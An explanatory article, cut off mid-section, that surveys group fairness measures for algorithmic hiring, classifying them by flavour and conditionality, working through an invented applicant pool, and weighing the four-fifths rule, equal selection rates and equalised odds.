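# Group fairness measures for algorithmic hiring, classified by flavour and conditionality

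## Hiring algorithms and the two dimensions of a fairness measure

Algorithmic hiring is the use of software to make or support decisions about recruiting and assessing workers. Such software determines who sees a job advertisement, ranks CVs against a vacancy and scores recorded interviews. A group fairness measure is a statistic for checking those decisions by comparing a figure for one group of candidates, such as the share of women a system puts forward, with the same figure for another group. Dozens of these measures exist, and a system can pass one and fail another because each reflects a different idea of what employers owe candidates.

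*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average job posting draws more than 100 candidates, which gives employers a reason to automate hiring. In experiments with matched applications, employers contacted black applicants less often than otherwise identical white ones, so human recruiters are not a neutral benchmark. Some advocates therefore hope that software will replace biased judgement, while critics expect it to automate the discrimination already present in the data. Fabris and colleagues consider it an open question which kinds of algorithmic hiring, if any, improve on older methods.

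The survey draws on computer science, law and philosophy to classify fairness measures along several dimensions. Two of them, flavour and conditionality, bear directly on what counts as fair. Flavour is the property of a hiring system being measured, such as who gets the favourable decision or how accurate the predictions are. Conditionality is whether a group difference counts as acceptable when qualifications or other legitimate variables explain it. An employer who decides to measure who gets an interview has chosen a flavour, but must still choose whether to compare all women with all men or only those with similar qualifications.

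### Where algorithms enter hiring

Fabris and colleagues divide hiring into four stages: sourcing, screening, selection and evaluation. Sourcing means assembling a large pool of candidates, and it is the stage where algorithms have historically been most prominent. Advertising platforms choose which users see a job ad, recommender systems suggest vacancies to job seekers, and search tools rank CVs for recruiters.

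*Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) describes the system at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency that employs Kaya and owns the country's largest job portal. The agency holds more than 160,000 CVs. For each vacancy, a neural network takes the text of the job posting and of a CV and outputs a matching score. Recruiters see a list of the highest-scoring CVs and can search further themselves before contacting a shortlist of candidates and encouraging them to apply. Candidates whom the system ranks low miss only this encouragement, but they may never hear about the job.

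At the screening stage, employers cut the pool down to a number that people can examine closely. Some vendors analyse how candidates play short computer games, while others use questionnaires or chatbots. In an asynchronous video interview, the candidate records answers to set questions, and a model infers personality traits or "hireability" from the words, tone of voice and, in some systems, the face.

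In the next stage, selection, human resources staff interview the remaining candidates and make offers, sometimes with software that runs background checks or estimates what pay a candidate would accept. Evaluation happens after hiring and covers performance ratings, promotion and dismissal. It belongs in the scheme because its data are used in earlier stages. For example, a vendor may use the records of past employees to train a CV-ranking model to predict how long a recruit will stay. Where harassment has driven women or disabled workers out of their jobs early, those records show short tenure, and a model that favours long tenure will rank similar applicants lower.

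The stages of hiring overlap. A program that scores CVs against a job description can be used for sourcing, when a recruiter is looking for people to approach, or for screening, once applications have arrived. Research covers the stages unevenly. Of the 20 datasets that Fabris and colleagues found in fairness research on hiring, 11 concern sourcing, 8 screening, 1 evaluation and none selection.

Decisions at one hiring stage limit what an auditor can learn at the next. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that a model may satisfy a fairness criterion among the people who reach it even if an unfair process selected them. If a platform shows an engineering job mostly to men, an audit of the CVs that arrive will miss the women who never applied. Every fairness audit of this kind compares a group's share of favourable decisions against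 a reference population, which changes from stage to stage.

### Candidates, records and decisions

Most measures need only a few symbols. For each candidate, x stands for the features, which are education, skills, experience and other non-sensitive information. The sensitive attribute s, such as gender, ethnicity, age or disability, defines the groups, and g denotes one group. The recorded qualification y is whatever the developers treat as the truth about a candidate. In the simplest case, y = 1 for someone recorded as qualified and y = 0 for everyone else. The decision is ŷ (read "y-hat"), with ŷ = 1 for the favourable one. It is usually based on a score r, which the system calculates from the features. An employer can select everyone who scores above a threshold, or the k candidates with the highest scores.

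A group's selection rate, Pr(ŷ = 1 | s = g), is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. The term applies at every stage of hiring, not only the one called selection. Being shown a job ad, appearing among the first 25 search results and being invited to interview can all count as favourable decisions.

The definition of y includes the word "recorded" because the record may be a poor or biased guide to who can do the job. In one collection of roughly 900,000 CVs from American IT firms, y marks whether the firm called the applicant back. In a set of 10,000 YouTube clips used in several studies of video interviews, y comes from paid online workers who watched strangers talk and judged whether each should get a job interview.

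An invented pool of 1,000 applicants makes the symbols concrete.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Recorded as qualified (y = 1) | 300 | 120 |
| of whom the system selects | 240 | 96 |
| Not recorded as qualified (y = 0) | 300 | 280 |
| of whom the system selects | 30 | 28 |
| All selected (ŷ = 1) | 270 | 124 |

The base rate, the share of a group recorded as qualified, is 50 per cent for men and 30 per cent for women. The system selects 45 per cent of all men and 31 per cent of all women. In each group, it selects 80 per cent of the candidates recorded as qualified and 10 per cent of the rest. Whether the system is fair to women depends on which comparison one thinks matters.

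All of these measures are group fairness measures because they compare groups, regardless of which individuals make up the figures. If the system replaced the 30 unqualified men it selected with 30 other unqualified men, 60 men would receive a different decision, but the numbers in the table would stay the same.

Individual fairness requires that similar candidates receive similar decisions. Mitchell and colleagues give the usual formal version, which defines a distance m(i, j) between any two candidates i and j and requires |ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ| ≤ m(i, j), so that decisions differ by no more than the candidates do. Choosing the distance is hard because someone must decide, for example, whether a candidate with a degree and two years' experience is closer to one with no degree and eight years' experience or to a fresh graduate. A biased answer builds the bias into the standard itself. Developers can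 avoid writing down a formula by asking people only whether particular pairs should get similar treatment. Fabris and colleagues found only one article in hiring research that treated individual fairness, an analysis of a candidate ranking system by Markert, Ahouzi and Debus.

### Five flavours

The word "flavour" comes from Mitchell and colleagues, who use it informally in their 2021 catalogue of fairness definitions in the *Annual Review of Statistics and Its Application*. Some of their flavours, such as equal predictions or equal decisions across groups, require only data. Others require a distance between individuals or a causal model of how the sensitive attribute affects the decision. Fabris and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean the property of the system that a measure evaluates, and their groupings differ from those in the catalogue. The true positive rate (TPR), for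 example, is the share of candidates recorded as qualified whom the system selects. The catalogue groups gaps in TPR with the equal-prediction measures, while the survey by Fabris and colleagues groups them with the outcome measures.

Outcome fairness is about what candidates want, which is to see the ad, get the interview or win the job. An outcome measure compares how often each group gets it. Selection rates and true positive rates are both outcome measures. True positive rates also involve a record of who is qualified, but they still track a decision that the candidate hopes for.

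Accuracy fairness is closer to the employer's interest in correct predictions. To measure it, the auditor compares how often, or by how much, the system errs in each group, ignoring whether the errors help or harm the candidate. Suppose a model scores every man half a point above the rating that human assessors gave him and every woman half a point below hers. The average error size is half a point in both groups, so comparing error sizes shows no gap. An outcome measure that keeps the direction of the error shows a gap of one point in men's favour.

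Process fairness concerns the procedure that leads to the decision. In the wider literature, researchers have tested it by asking people whether they approve of using a given feature for a given purpose. Hiring research instead measures how well the features predict the sensitive attribute, which is easier to compute. A feature that reveals the attribute is called a proxy. Names and spoken languages in a CV can reveal a migration background, and the timbre of a voice can reveal gender, so deleting the gender field from a file may do little to hide a candidate's gender. This approach relies on the strong assumption that a system with no information about the sensitive attribute will decide fairly.

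Impact fairness measures compare, across groups, the benefits and harms that a decision brings to candidates. Such measures are rare because they require a model of the labour market as well as of the system. The only one Fabris and colleagues found compares the average wages of the jobs that a recommender matches to women and to men. Finally, representational fairness concerns stereotypes. In hiring, these arise mainly in job descriptions, where stereotypically male language such as "leadership" can make a post less attractive to women.

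People in different positions may well prefer different flavours. Kaya and Bogers interviewed 40 people around the Danish system (10 recruiters, 16 other employees of the agency, 9 job seekers and 5 companies) about their experiences of unfairness, and tried to map each party's idea of fairness to existing measures. Earlier empirical work on hiring had studied one party at a time. Kaya and Bogers do not claim that the parties face similar harms, since a job seeker can lose work to discrimination, which is far worse than a poor shortlist.

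A measure's flavour is separate from the stage of hiring where researchers use it. They have measured outcome fairness in ad delivery, CV ranking and video interviews, and process fairness in both CVs and video interviews. For video interviews, they have measured accuracy fairness as well. The wage comparison comes from a study of job recommendation, which is part of sourcing, even though wages might seem to belong to the end of the pipeline.

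### Conditionality

An unconditional fairness measure counts all differences between groups, while a conditional measure leaves out those explained by a chosen set of variables. In the example pool, the women's selection rate is 14 percentage points below the men's, but women and men with the same recorded qualifications fared equally. People who agree on these figures can still disagree about whether differences in recorded qualifications justify the gap.

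For this dimension, Fabris and colleagues cite *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* by Xu, Cui and colleagues (2020). Its motivating example is graduate admission at Berkeley in the 1970s, where men had a higher admission rate overall, but this pattern changed once analysts accounted for the departments to which people had applied. Xu and colleagues call department choice a "fair variable" and use F for the set of all such variables. A decision is conditionally fair if, among people with the same value of F, it is statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. This is written ŷ ⊥ s | F, where ⊥ means independence and the bar means "given". Xu and colleagues acknowledge a closely related earlier idea, the "explanatory variables" of Kamiran and colleagues (2013).

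With no fair variables, the definition reduces to demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across whole groups. With F set to y, it becomes equalised odds, which requires equal selection rates across groups among candidates recorded as qualified and, separately, among those who are not. To measure how far a system falls short, Xu and colleagues average the absolute gap in selection rates between the groups over the values of F, weighting each value by the share of people who have it. On the example pool, the result is 14 points when F is empty and zero when F is y.

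The result therefore depends largely on the choice of F. Besides y, an auditor can choose part of x, such as education or years of experience. Requiring equal selection rates among candidates who share these legitimate characteristics is called conditional demographic parity (CDP). If the auditor instead conditions on all of x, almost any system passes. A system that calculates ŷ from x alone gives the same decision to any two candidates with identical features, so no gap between groups can remain, however many proxies x contains. Mitchell and colleagues identify this extreme version with "fairness through unawareness", the practice of withholding the sensitive attribute from the model.

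Partial conditioning can hide discrimination, as the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) explains in its chapter *Classification*. An employer who wants to discriminate could require more schooling than the job needs, knowing that one group has less of it. An auditor who compares only candidates with equal education would miss this, because education is the means of discrimination.

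Comparing like with like also becomes impractical with many variables. It requires splitting the candidates into cells, one for each combination of values, and most cells then hold too few people for a comparison. Continuous variables such as exact years of experience make this problem worse. Xu and colleagues wrote their paper largely to avoid it when training a model. They add a penalty to the training objective that pushes decisions towards conditional independence without requiring a separate model for each cell.

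The choice of variables reflects a view about the data. Mitchell and colleagues describe two assumptions that Friedler and colleagues set out in 2016. Under "what you see is what you get", the records track candidates' real qualities closely enough that the base rates of 50 and 30 per cent in the example pool are facts about the applicants and may justify a gap in selection. Under "we're all equal", the groups do not differ on average in what matters for the job, so the same 20-point difference is a fault in the records and does not justify a gap. A person can also accept the records as accurate but consider the difference unfair because unequal schooling or childcare produced it, and better measurement would not resolve that disagreement.

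### The survey's 21 measures

To collect measures, Fabris and colleagues searched IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and Google Scholar for articles whose titles combined words for algorithms, hiring and fairness, using many variants of each. They checked the top 100 results by hand and kept those that audited fairness quantitatively or introduced a new method. This excluded work on freelancing, on how people perceive hiring algorithms, and on purely qualitative questions. They then followed citations backwards and forwards from the articles they kept. Finally, they checked related surveys and specialist venues, where they found one more dataset but no more articles.

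The journal first received the manuscript in September 2023, so the counts mostly reflect research up to about that date. They also reflect what researchers publish, which may differ from what employers calculate in private. The search found 21 main measures.

| Flavour | No condition (10) | Conditional on y (9) | Conditional on x (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (13) | Skew at k (skew@k); normalised discounted cumulative KL divergence (NDKL); disparate impact ratio (DI); demographic disparity (DD); representation in positive predicted (RPP); discounted representation difference (DRD); score KL divergence (SKL) | True positive rate difference (TPRD); false negative rate ratio (FNRR); mean error difference (MED); root mean square of TPRD (RMS); extended equality of opportunity (xEO) | Log rank regression (LRR) |
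| Accuracy (3) | None | Mean absolute error (MAE); balanced classification rate difference (BCRD); mutual information difference (MID) | None |
| Process (3) | Sensitive AUC (sAUC) | Mutual information amplification (MIA) | Ground truth regression (GTR) |
| Impact (1) | Salary difference (SD) | None | None |
| Representational (1) | Gender bias score (GBS) | None | None |

Outcome measures dominate, and Fabris and colleagues see in this a strong influence of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law that compares selection rates. But the number of measures in a cell is a poor guide to how often they are used. Sensitive AUC, a single process measure, appears in six of the articles, while the three accuracy measures together appear in three, all on video data.

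Every accuracy measure depends on y because accuracy can only be judged against a record. Any bias in the record passes into the measure. Only two measures condition on x, although comparing candidates with the same education or experience is probably close to what many employers mean by treating like cases alike. Both use regression to estimate how much the sensitive attribute still predicts once the features are included. Log rank regression predicts a candidate's position in search results, while ground truth regression predicts the recorded qualification. Log rank regression suits outsiders who audit a company without its cooperation. They can see only some of the features behind a ranking, so they avoid the problem of conditioning on all of them, but any remaining gap may reflect a legitimate feature they could not see.

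The survey also lists more technical properties, such as whether a measure covers one threshold or cut-off or many, and how easily its value shows which group is worse off and by how much. The property that matters most in practice may be the number of groups a measure can handle. Only five of the 21 measures handle more than two without adaptation, which makes the others awkward to use for ethnicity.

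### Independence, separation and sufficiency

General writing on fairness in machine learning usually classifies the criteria differently. In *Classification*, Barocas and colleagues reduce them, with some simplification, to three. Independence requires that the score have no statistical relation to the sensitive attribute (r ⊥ s). Separation requires the same among people with the same recorded qualification (r ⊥ s | y). Sufficiency requires that recorded qualification have no statistical relation to the sensitive attribute among people with the same score (y ⊥ s | r).

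For yes-or-no decisions, independence means equal selection rates. The example pool fails this test because the system selects 45 per cent of the men and 31 per cent of the women. Separation means an equal true positive rate and an equal false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of candidates not recorded as qualified whom the system selects. The pool passes, with rates of 80 and 10 per cent for both groups. Sufficiency means that selected men and selected women are equally likely to be recorded as qualified, which an employer reading the shortlist might care about. The pool fails this test because 240 of the 270 selected men (89 per cent) are recorded as qualified, compared with 96 of the 124 selected women (77 per cent). Sufficiency also requires equal rates among rejected candidates, but 18 per cent of the rejected men and 9 per cent of the rejected women are recorded as qualified.

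These failures follow from arithmetic. If b is a group's base rate, its selection rate equals TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b). When men and women have the same TPR and the same FPR, their selection rates differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates, which in the pool is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The selection rates are equal only if the base rates match or if TPR equals FPR, which would mean the system picks qualified candidates no more often than unqualified ones. Mitchell and colleagues review similar results for the other pairs. Independence and sufficiency can hold together only with equal base rates, while separation and sufficiency need either equal base rates or, special cases aside, perfect prediction.

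The conflict became a public argument in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants in American courts will reoffend. ProPublica showed that, among defendants who were not rearrested, the tool had wrongly rated black defendants as high risk twice as often as others. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for every race. Both were right, but because rearrest rates differed by race and the predictions were imperfect, no adjustment to the tool could have met both standards.

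The three criteria overlap only partly with flavour and conditionality. Independence corresponds to outcome measures with no condition, and separation to outcome measures conditional on y. The criteria involve only the score, the record and the sensitive attribute, so they don't cover the wage that a recommended job pays or the wording of an advertisement. Sufficiency has no direct counterpart among the 21 hiring measures, because none compares how often the selected members of each group turn out to be recorded as qualified. One possible reason is that developers often come close to sufficiency without imposing a fairness constraint. *Classification* illustrates this with a standard model trained on American census data to predict income. Without such a constraint, its scores were almost equally reliable for the three largest racial groups, and for men and women.

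## Equal selection rates for all groups

Independence, also called demographic parity or statistical parity, requires an employer to select the same share of every group, regardless of who is recorded as qualified. In the example pool, more of the men are recorded as qualified, but under independence that does not justify the gap in selection rates.

### The case for leaving out the records

An auditor can calculate selection rates on the day a shortlist goes out, knowing only who applied, which group each applicant belongs to and whom the system selected. Records of qualification are harder to get. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) observes that it is often unclear what an employer is looking for in an applicant, let alone how to measure it. Job performance takes months to show, and employers see it only for the people they hire. Selection rates are also easy to explain, for example by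 saying that a system put forward 45 of every 100 men and 31 of every 100 women.

Another argument for equal selection rates is that past ratings may be biased. If earlier recruiters underrated women, a model that copies their ratings will look accurate, and a measure conditional on y may show no problem. Comparing selection rates does not require the ratings, so it still reveals the gap. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) therefore recommends the measure where flawed or biased measurement makes y untrustworthy, and *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) extends the advice to cases where y is missing. Equal rates also limit the damage that proxies can do, as even *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early and influential critique of the measure, acknowledges. When the rates match exactly, the model's ability to infer gender from a voice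 or a list of hobbies makes no difference to the totals.

Some researchers call this requirement "non-conservative" because, as *Fair Models in Credit* (2023) explains, even a perfect classifier generally fails it. In the example pool, a system whose decisions matched the records exactly would select 50 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. This 20-point gap is wider than the imperfect system's 14-point gap. An employer who adopts equal rates therefore commits to changing the outcome even where the predictions contain no errors.

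### When equal rates are justified

Whether employers should make that change is a moral question, but *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) argues that much of the literature has answered it with mathematics. The paper starts from the assumption that "we're all equal", which it says can mean either that groups have the same innate potential at birth or that they have the same abilities when they apply for a job. It uses the term "life's bias" for the effect of schools, family income and other circumstances on how far people realise their potential between birth and application. Measurement bias comes later, when a CV or a test misstates people's abilities.

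In their hiring example, two groups of applicants for a sales job are born with the same average potential to sell, but one group has less money, so more of its members take odd jobs instead of unpaid internships. By the time its members apply, their sales skills are weaker on average. Their CVs show this accurately, so a better test would not close the gap. On a strict reading of the earlier framework by Friedler and colleagues, equal selection rates are appropriate only when the groups' present abilities are equal and the measurements distort them, so this employer would have no reason to equalise the rates.

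Hertweck and colleagues find that answer hard to defend. The usual moral complaint about measurement bias is that it disadvantages candidates for something outside their control, and candidates do not control their parents' income either. They therefore consider a broader rule, under which equal rates are justified if and only if groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or *unjust* life's bias has caused the differences between them.

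The word "unjust" makes the rule depend on a theory of justice, so two people who agree on every fact about the applicants could still disagree about whether to equalise selection rates. Luck egalitarians object to any inequality that people are not responsible for and that institutions could have prevented. John Rawls accepted some inequalities that stem from native talent and motivation, provided that social class at birth plays no part and the arrangement does the most for the worst off. On another view, parents who read bedtime stories to their children never act unjustly, even if the custom is more common in some cultures and leads to a gap in test scores.

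Hertweck and colleagues then argue that their own rule fails in both directions. In their first counterexample, discrimination has forced one group to live near polluting factories, so more of its babies develop a severe disorder before birth. A therapy prevents the disorder but causes migraines, and a perfect test identifies who needs it. The groups have equal potential and the injustice is clear, yet nobody has a reason to want equal treatment rates, because equalising them would mean withholding the therapy from someone who needs it or causing migraines in someone who doesn't need it.

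The other counterexample involves rescue drones after a flood. One group lives mostly in a dense city and the other in the suburbs, only because people have a mild innate preference for living near their own group. Sending the drones where they save the most people gives city residents perhaps ten times the chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues think a fair policy would make these chances more equal, balanced against the number of lives saved, even though no past injustice caused the difference. They admit this example is less robust than the medical one.

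Hiring looks more like the flood than the clinic, since most applicants want the job, whereas a healthy patient does not want the therapy. The comparison is imperfect because a job beyond someone's skills can also harm them. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the causes of a group difference cannot settle the matter alone, and that one must also consider how the decisions distribute benefits. Hooker and Leben (2024) address this kind of question with a social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by the benefits each person receives. Their analysis can justify equal selection rates under certain conditions but often requires unequal rates. The moral case for equal rates therefore depends on conditions, and an employer who relies on it needs to say which ones hold.

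### Ratio and difference

The two simplest measures compare selection rates by division or by subtraction. The disparate impact ratio (DI) divides the lowest group rate by the highest:

DI = min Pr(ŷ = 1 | s = g) / max Pr(ŷ = 1 | s = g),

where the minimum and maximum run over all groups g. The selection-rate difference, which the survey by Fabris and colleagues lists as demographic disparity (DD), subtracts the rate for everyone outside a group from the rate for that group:

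DD = Pr(ŷ = 1 | s = g) − Pr(ŷ = 1 | s ≠ g).

In the example pool, DI is 0.31 / 0.45 = 0.69, and the difference for women is 0.31 − 0.45 = −0.14, or 14 percentage points to their disadvantage. For a ranked list, the auditor counts everyone in the top k positions as selected.

The two measures can give opposite impressions when selection rates are very low. Suppose an employer hires 2 per cent of men and 0.1 per cent of women. The difference is only 1.9 percentage points, but the ratio is 0.05, so a man is 20 times as likely to be hired. Fabris and colleagues warn that the difference misses such large disparities.

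The ratio can hide a large disparity when selection rates are high. If a first screening passes 98 per cent of men and 88 per cent of women, DI is a reassuring 0.90, although the screening rejects women six times as often as men. The difference between the rates is 10 percentage points whether it is calculated from selections or rejections. DI is therefore more informative for a competitive final stage than for an early filter that removes few people. Publishing the rates themselves avoids the problem.

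Systems with more than two outcomes need a comparison of rates across groups for each outcome. For example, some employers sort candidates into "highly recommend", "recommend" and "do not recommend". Merging the top two categories could produce equal rates for men and women while hiding that most of the "highly recommend" ratings go to men.

### The four-fifths calculation

The four-fifths rule adds a cut-off to DI. Under the American guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group rate. The pool's ratio of 0.69 is below the cut-off. With the men's rate unchanged, the system would have to select 144 women to reach 0.8, 20 more than it does now, and 180 to reach full equality. The legal standing of the guidelines is uncertain, as Law360's *EEOC Poised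 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the responsible agency has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them.

The ratio is unreliable in small samples. If an employer selects 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, DI is 0.75 and the employer fails, though selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An employer that fills seven places from ten applicants in each group cannot pass, because four to three is the most even split possible.

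A significance test helps to separate such cases from real patterns. One common version calculates

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes and p is the rate for both groups together. By convention, a value of at least 1.96 counts as significant. For 4 of 10 against 3 of 10, z is about 0.5. For 400 of 1,000 against 300 of 1,000, the ratio is still 0.75 but z is 4.7. The guidelines themselves allow for this. A large gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, while a gap that passes the four-fifths test may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

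*AgentFairBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents discriminate. Only one of its 34 comparisons had a ratio below 0.80. In that comparison, a language model selected 50.0 per cent of candidates with names typical of white men and 64.6 per cent of those with names typical of black women, a ratio of 0.774. A separate randomisation test also found a gap there. The paper still treats the ratio as a screening statistic, because its 24 hand-picked synthetic profiles are not a population and the four-fifths rule does not account for sampling error.

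With large samples, the danger is instead that the auditor may pool decisions that should stay separate. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor pymetrics had assessed all the applicants by scoring how they played online games. Across all positions, its software recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The ratio of 0.90 is comfortably above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

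Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 10.6 per cent showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The affected positions had attracted about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates. The vendor aims to remove such gaps from every model it builds, so the result suggests that a check before deployment is not enough. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate why the pooled figure misleads with a hypothetical vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses but could still have equal overall selection rates for men and women.

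The 0.8 threshold is now used beyond its original purpose. Hertweck and colleagues cite evidence that vendors of hiring software treat this rule of thumb as a hard constraint. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) applies it to the share of shortlisted candidates who stay on the list when testers change the candidates' demographic details, and extends it "by analogy" to measures of ranking quality. However, 0.8 has no special mathematical significance, and a score of 0.79 on a ranking measure is not equivalent to a selection ratio of 0.79.

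### Whole rankings and score ranges

DI and the selection-rate difference describe a system at a single cut-off. A recruiter who scrolls through a ranked list may stop after five names or after fifty, and the groups may fare differently at each point. Two measures in the survey address this without using any record of qualification. (Skew at k and NDKL, which also apply to rankings, need a target share for each group.)

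The discounted representation difference (DRD) adds a weight for each member of group g in a ranked list and subtracts one for everyone else. The weight at rank k is 1 / log₂(k + 1), so it falls from 1 at the top to 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43 at the next three ranks. This reflects the assumption that recruiters give less attention to lower positions. If a list has two men followed by two women, DRD for women is −1 − 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43 = −0.70. If the women move up to second and third place, it improves to −0.30. Selection rates with a cut-off at four would not change, because all four candidates are selected in both cases.

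The formula counts people without dividing by group size. In a pool of 600 men and 400 women, a ranking that mixed them in exact proportion would still produce a negative figure for women. An auditor should therefore compare DRD with the value a proportional ranking would give.

Score KL divergence (SKL) compares two groups' scores rather than their rankings. It uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With scores grouped into bands, SKL sums P × ln(P/Q) over all bands, where P and Q are the shares of the first and second group in each band. Suppose 50 per cent of women score low, 30 per cent medium and 20 per cent high, while the men's shares are 20, 30 and 50 per cent. SKL is then 0.5 × ln(2.5) + 0 + 0.2 × ln(0.4), or about 0.27. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, in which case no threshold can produce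 a gap in selection rates.

That makes SKL a strict test but a poor way to communicate a result. If the women and men in this example swapped scores, the figure would still be 0.27, so it does not show which group is worse off. Fabris and colleagues suggest that a measure at a single cut-off is enough where the threshold is fixed, but that a measure across many cut-offs is better where recruiters browse or adjust the threshold.

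### EquiHire's choice

Fabris and colleagues illustrate such choices with EquiHire, a fictitious company that wants to monitor its candidate search for fairness across ethnic groups. It starts with all 21 measures in the survey. Ethnicity has more than two values, so EquiHire drops measures built for two groups, including the selection-rate difference. It wants to describe its results in public documents, so it excludes measures that are hard to explain, such as NDKL and SKL. It learns how suitable candidates were only long after the hiring decisions, so it discards measures conditional on y. Because it can see the final decisions, it doesn't need a measure that covers many cut-offs. It chooses DI and adds a comparison of wages among the people hired through its systems.

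Of the five measures that handle several groups without adaptation, three depend on y and the fourth is NDKL, which leaves DI. The survey classifies the wage comparison as a two-group measure, so EquiHire would have to adapt it, as it could have adapted the selection-rate difference.

All of EquiHire's reasons are practical. The company never asks whether its ethnic groups differ in qualifications or whether such a difference would be unjust, and the moral argument depends on the answers to those questions. Fabris and colleagues present the scenario as an illustration, not a recommendation. A real company in this position could use DI for early warning and calculate a conditional measure once the delayed records arrive.

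### Objections and replies

Critics' main objection is that equal rates ignore real differences in qualification. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls the measure "seriously flawed", partly because it often makes accurate predictions much less useful. In the example pool, if the employer keeps its 394 places and equalises the rates, about 236 go to men and 158 to women. Only 120 women are recorded as qualified, so at least 38 places must go to women who are not, while at least 64 men recorded as qualified are rejected.

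Defenders can reply that the records are wrong and that some of those 38 women are qualified. If the records are right, defenders need the argument from unjust life's bias and must accept the downside. Equal rates then amount to affirmative action, a use that *State of the Art in Fair ML* explicitly recognises. Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examined the arguments in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and *Fairness Through Awareness* and found the case against equal rates "rather weak". But Räz also discusses how to balance different fairness considerations, which suggests a role for equal rates alongside other criteria.

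Another objection is that an employer can meet the target by choosing people carelessly. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (2020) describes a hypothetical company that hires 35 per cent of its male applicants after rigorous assessment and 35 per cent of its female applicants indiscriminately. *Fairness Through Awareness* reports that some firms whose audits count interviews with minority candidates apparently take less care to invite the strongest ones. If the people chosen this way do badly, their results can serve as an excuse for future discrimination. Equal rates for a whole group can also conceal unequal rates within it, for example if a company selects enough young women to make up for rejecting every older one.

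Other measures have the same weakness to some degree. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) notes that employers can manipulate separation and sufficiency. An employer could match the true positive rates of women and men, for instance, by selecting the weakest 80 per cent of the qualified women. *Machine learning fairness notions* accepts that several measures can be gamed but considers equal selection rates particularly easy to game, since picking people at random is enough to achieve them.

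A better defence is to combine equal rates with a second requirement. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) proposes making the predictions as useful as possible subject to parity, which gives the employer a reason to find the best candidates in each group. *Fairness Through Awareness* suggests keeping parity between groups while treating similar members of the same group similarly. Both proposals apply to the system's designers, and an outside auditor who sees only the selection rates cannot tell whether the designers have followed them.

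DI also treats all groups symmetrically, dividing the lowest rate by the highest regardless of which group has historically faced discrimination. In the *AgentFairBench* comparison, the names typical of white men had the lower rate, and DI flagged the gap just as it would have flagged the reverse. Dividing the black women's rate by the white men's would have given 1.29, which would not have been flagged. Fabris and colleagues call whether to treat groups symmetrically an important normative question that the fairness literature seldom acknowledges. One can argue for symmetry because every candidate has a claim to fair treatment, or against it because the aim is to correct a long-standing disadvantage. Reporting which group has the lower rate lets readers apply their own view.

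Finally, a selection rate cannot explain a single decision. A rejected woman learns nothing about her own case from a DI of 0.69, and a reviewer with thousands of files cannot tell from it which to reopen. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) offers an additional test for individual decisions. The auditor replaces a candidate's sensitive attributes and their proxies with the values of the advantaged group, runs the scoring system again and flags the decision if it changes.

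Barach tried the method on census income data and on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, neither of which contains hiring decisions. Reviewing the 5 per cent of cases that the method ranked highest uncovered 55 per cent of the harmed people, compared with 6 per cent when reviewers chose cases by group membership. A person counts as harmed if the substitution would reverse their rejection, so these figures show how efficiently the method finds harm by its own definition. The method also misses any proxy that the auditor has not listed. Correcting the flagged decisions raised DI substantially but not to the four-fifths level, because features that counted as merit were still correlated with the sensitive attributes. A system can therefore pass this audit of individual decisions and still select the groups at very different rates.

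## Equal selection rates among the equally qualified

Many people who object to equal selection rates for whole groups would accept them for candidates who can do the job equally well. On this view, an employer owes a qualified woman the same chance as a qualified man, but need not select women and men at equal rates overall if fewer women are qualified. The auditor must then decide which candidates are comparable, using either the recorded qualification y, such as a performance rating, or legitimate features from x, such as education or the job a person applied for.

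A comparison based on y requires y for every candidate, including those the system rejected, because an auditor cannot otherwise count how many of them were qualified. A comparison based on x can start as soon as applications arrive, but somebody must first decide which features may justify a difference in selection rates.

### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed two conditions based on y in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in every group, so for any two groups g and h,

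Pr(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = g) = Pr(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = h).

Equalised odds, which is separation applied to yes-or-no decisions, requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. In the example pool, the groups share a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent, so the system that failed the four-fifths test satisfies equalised odds.

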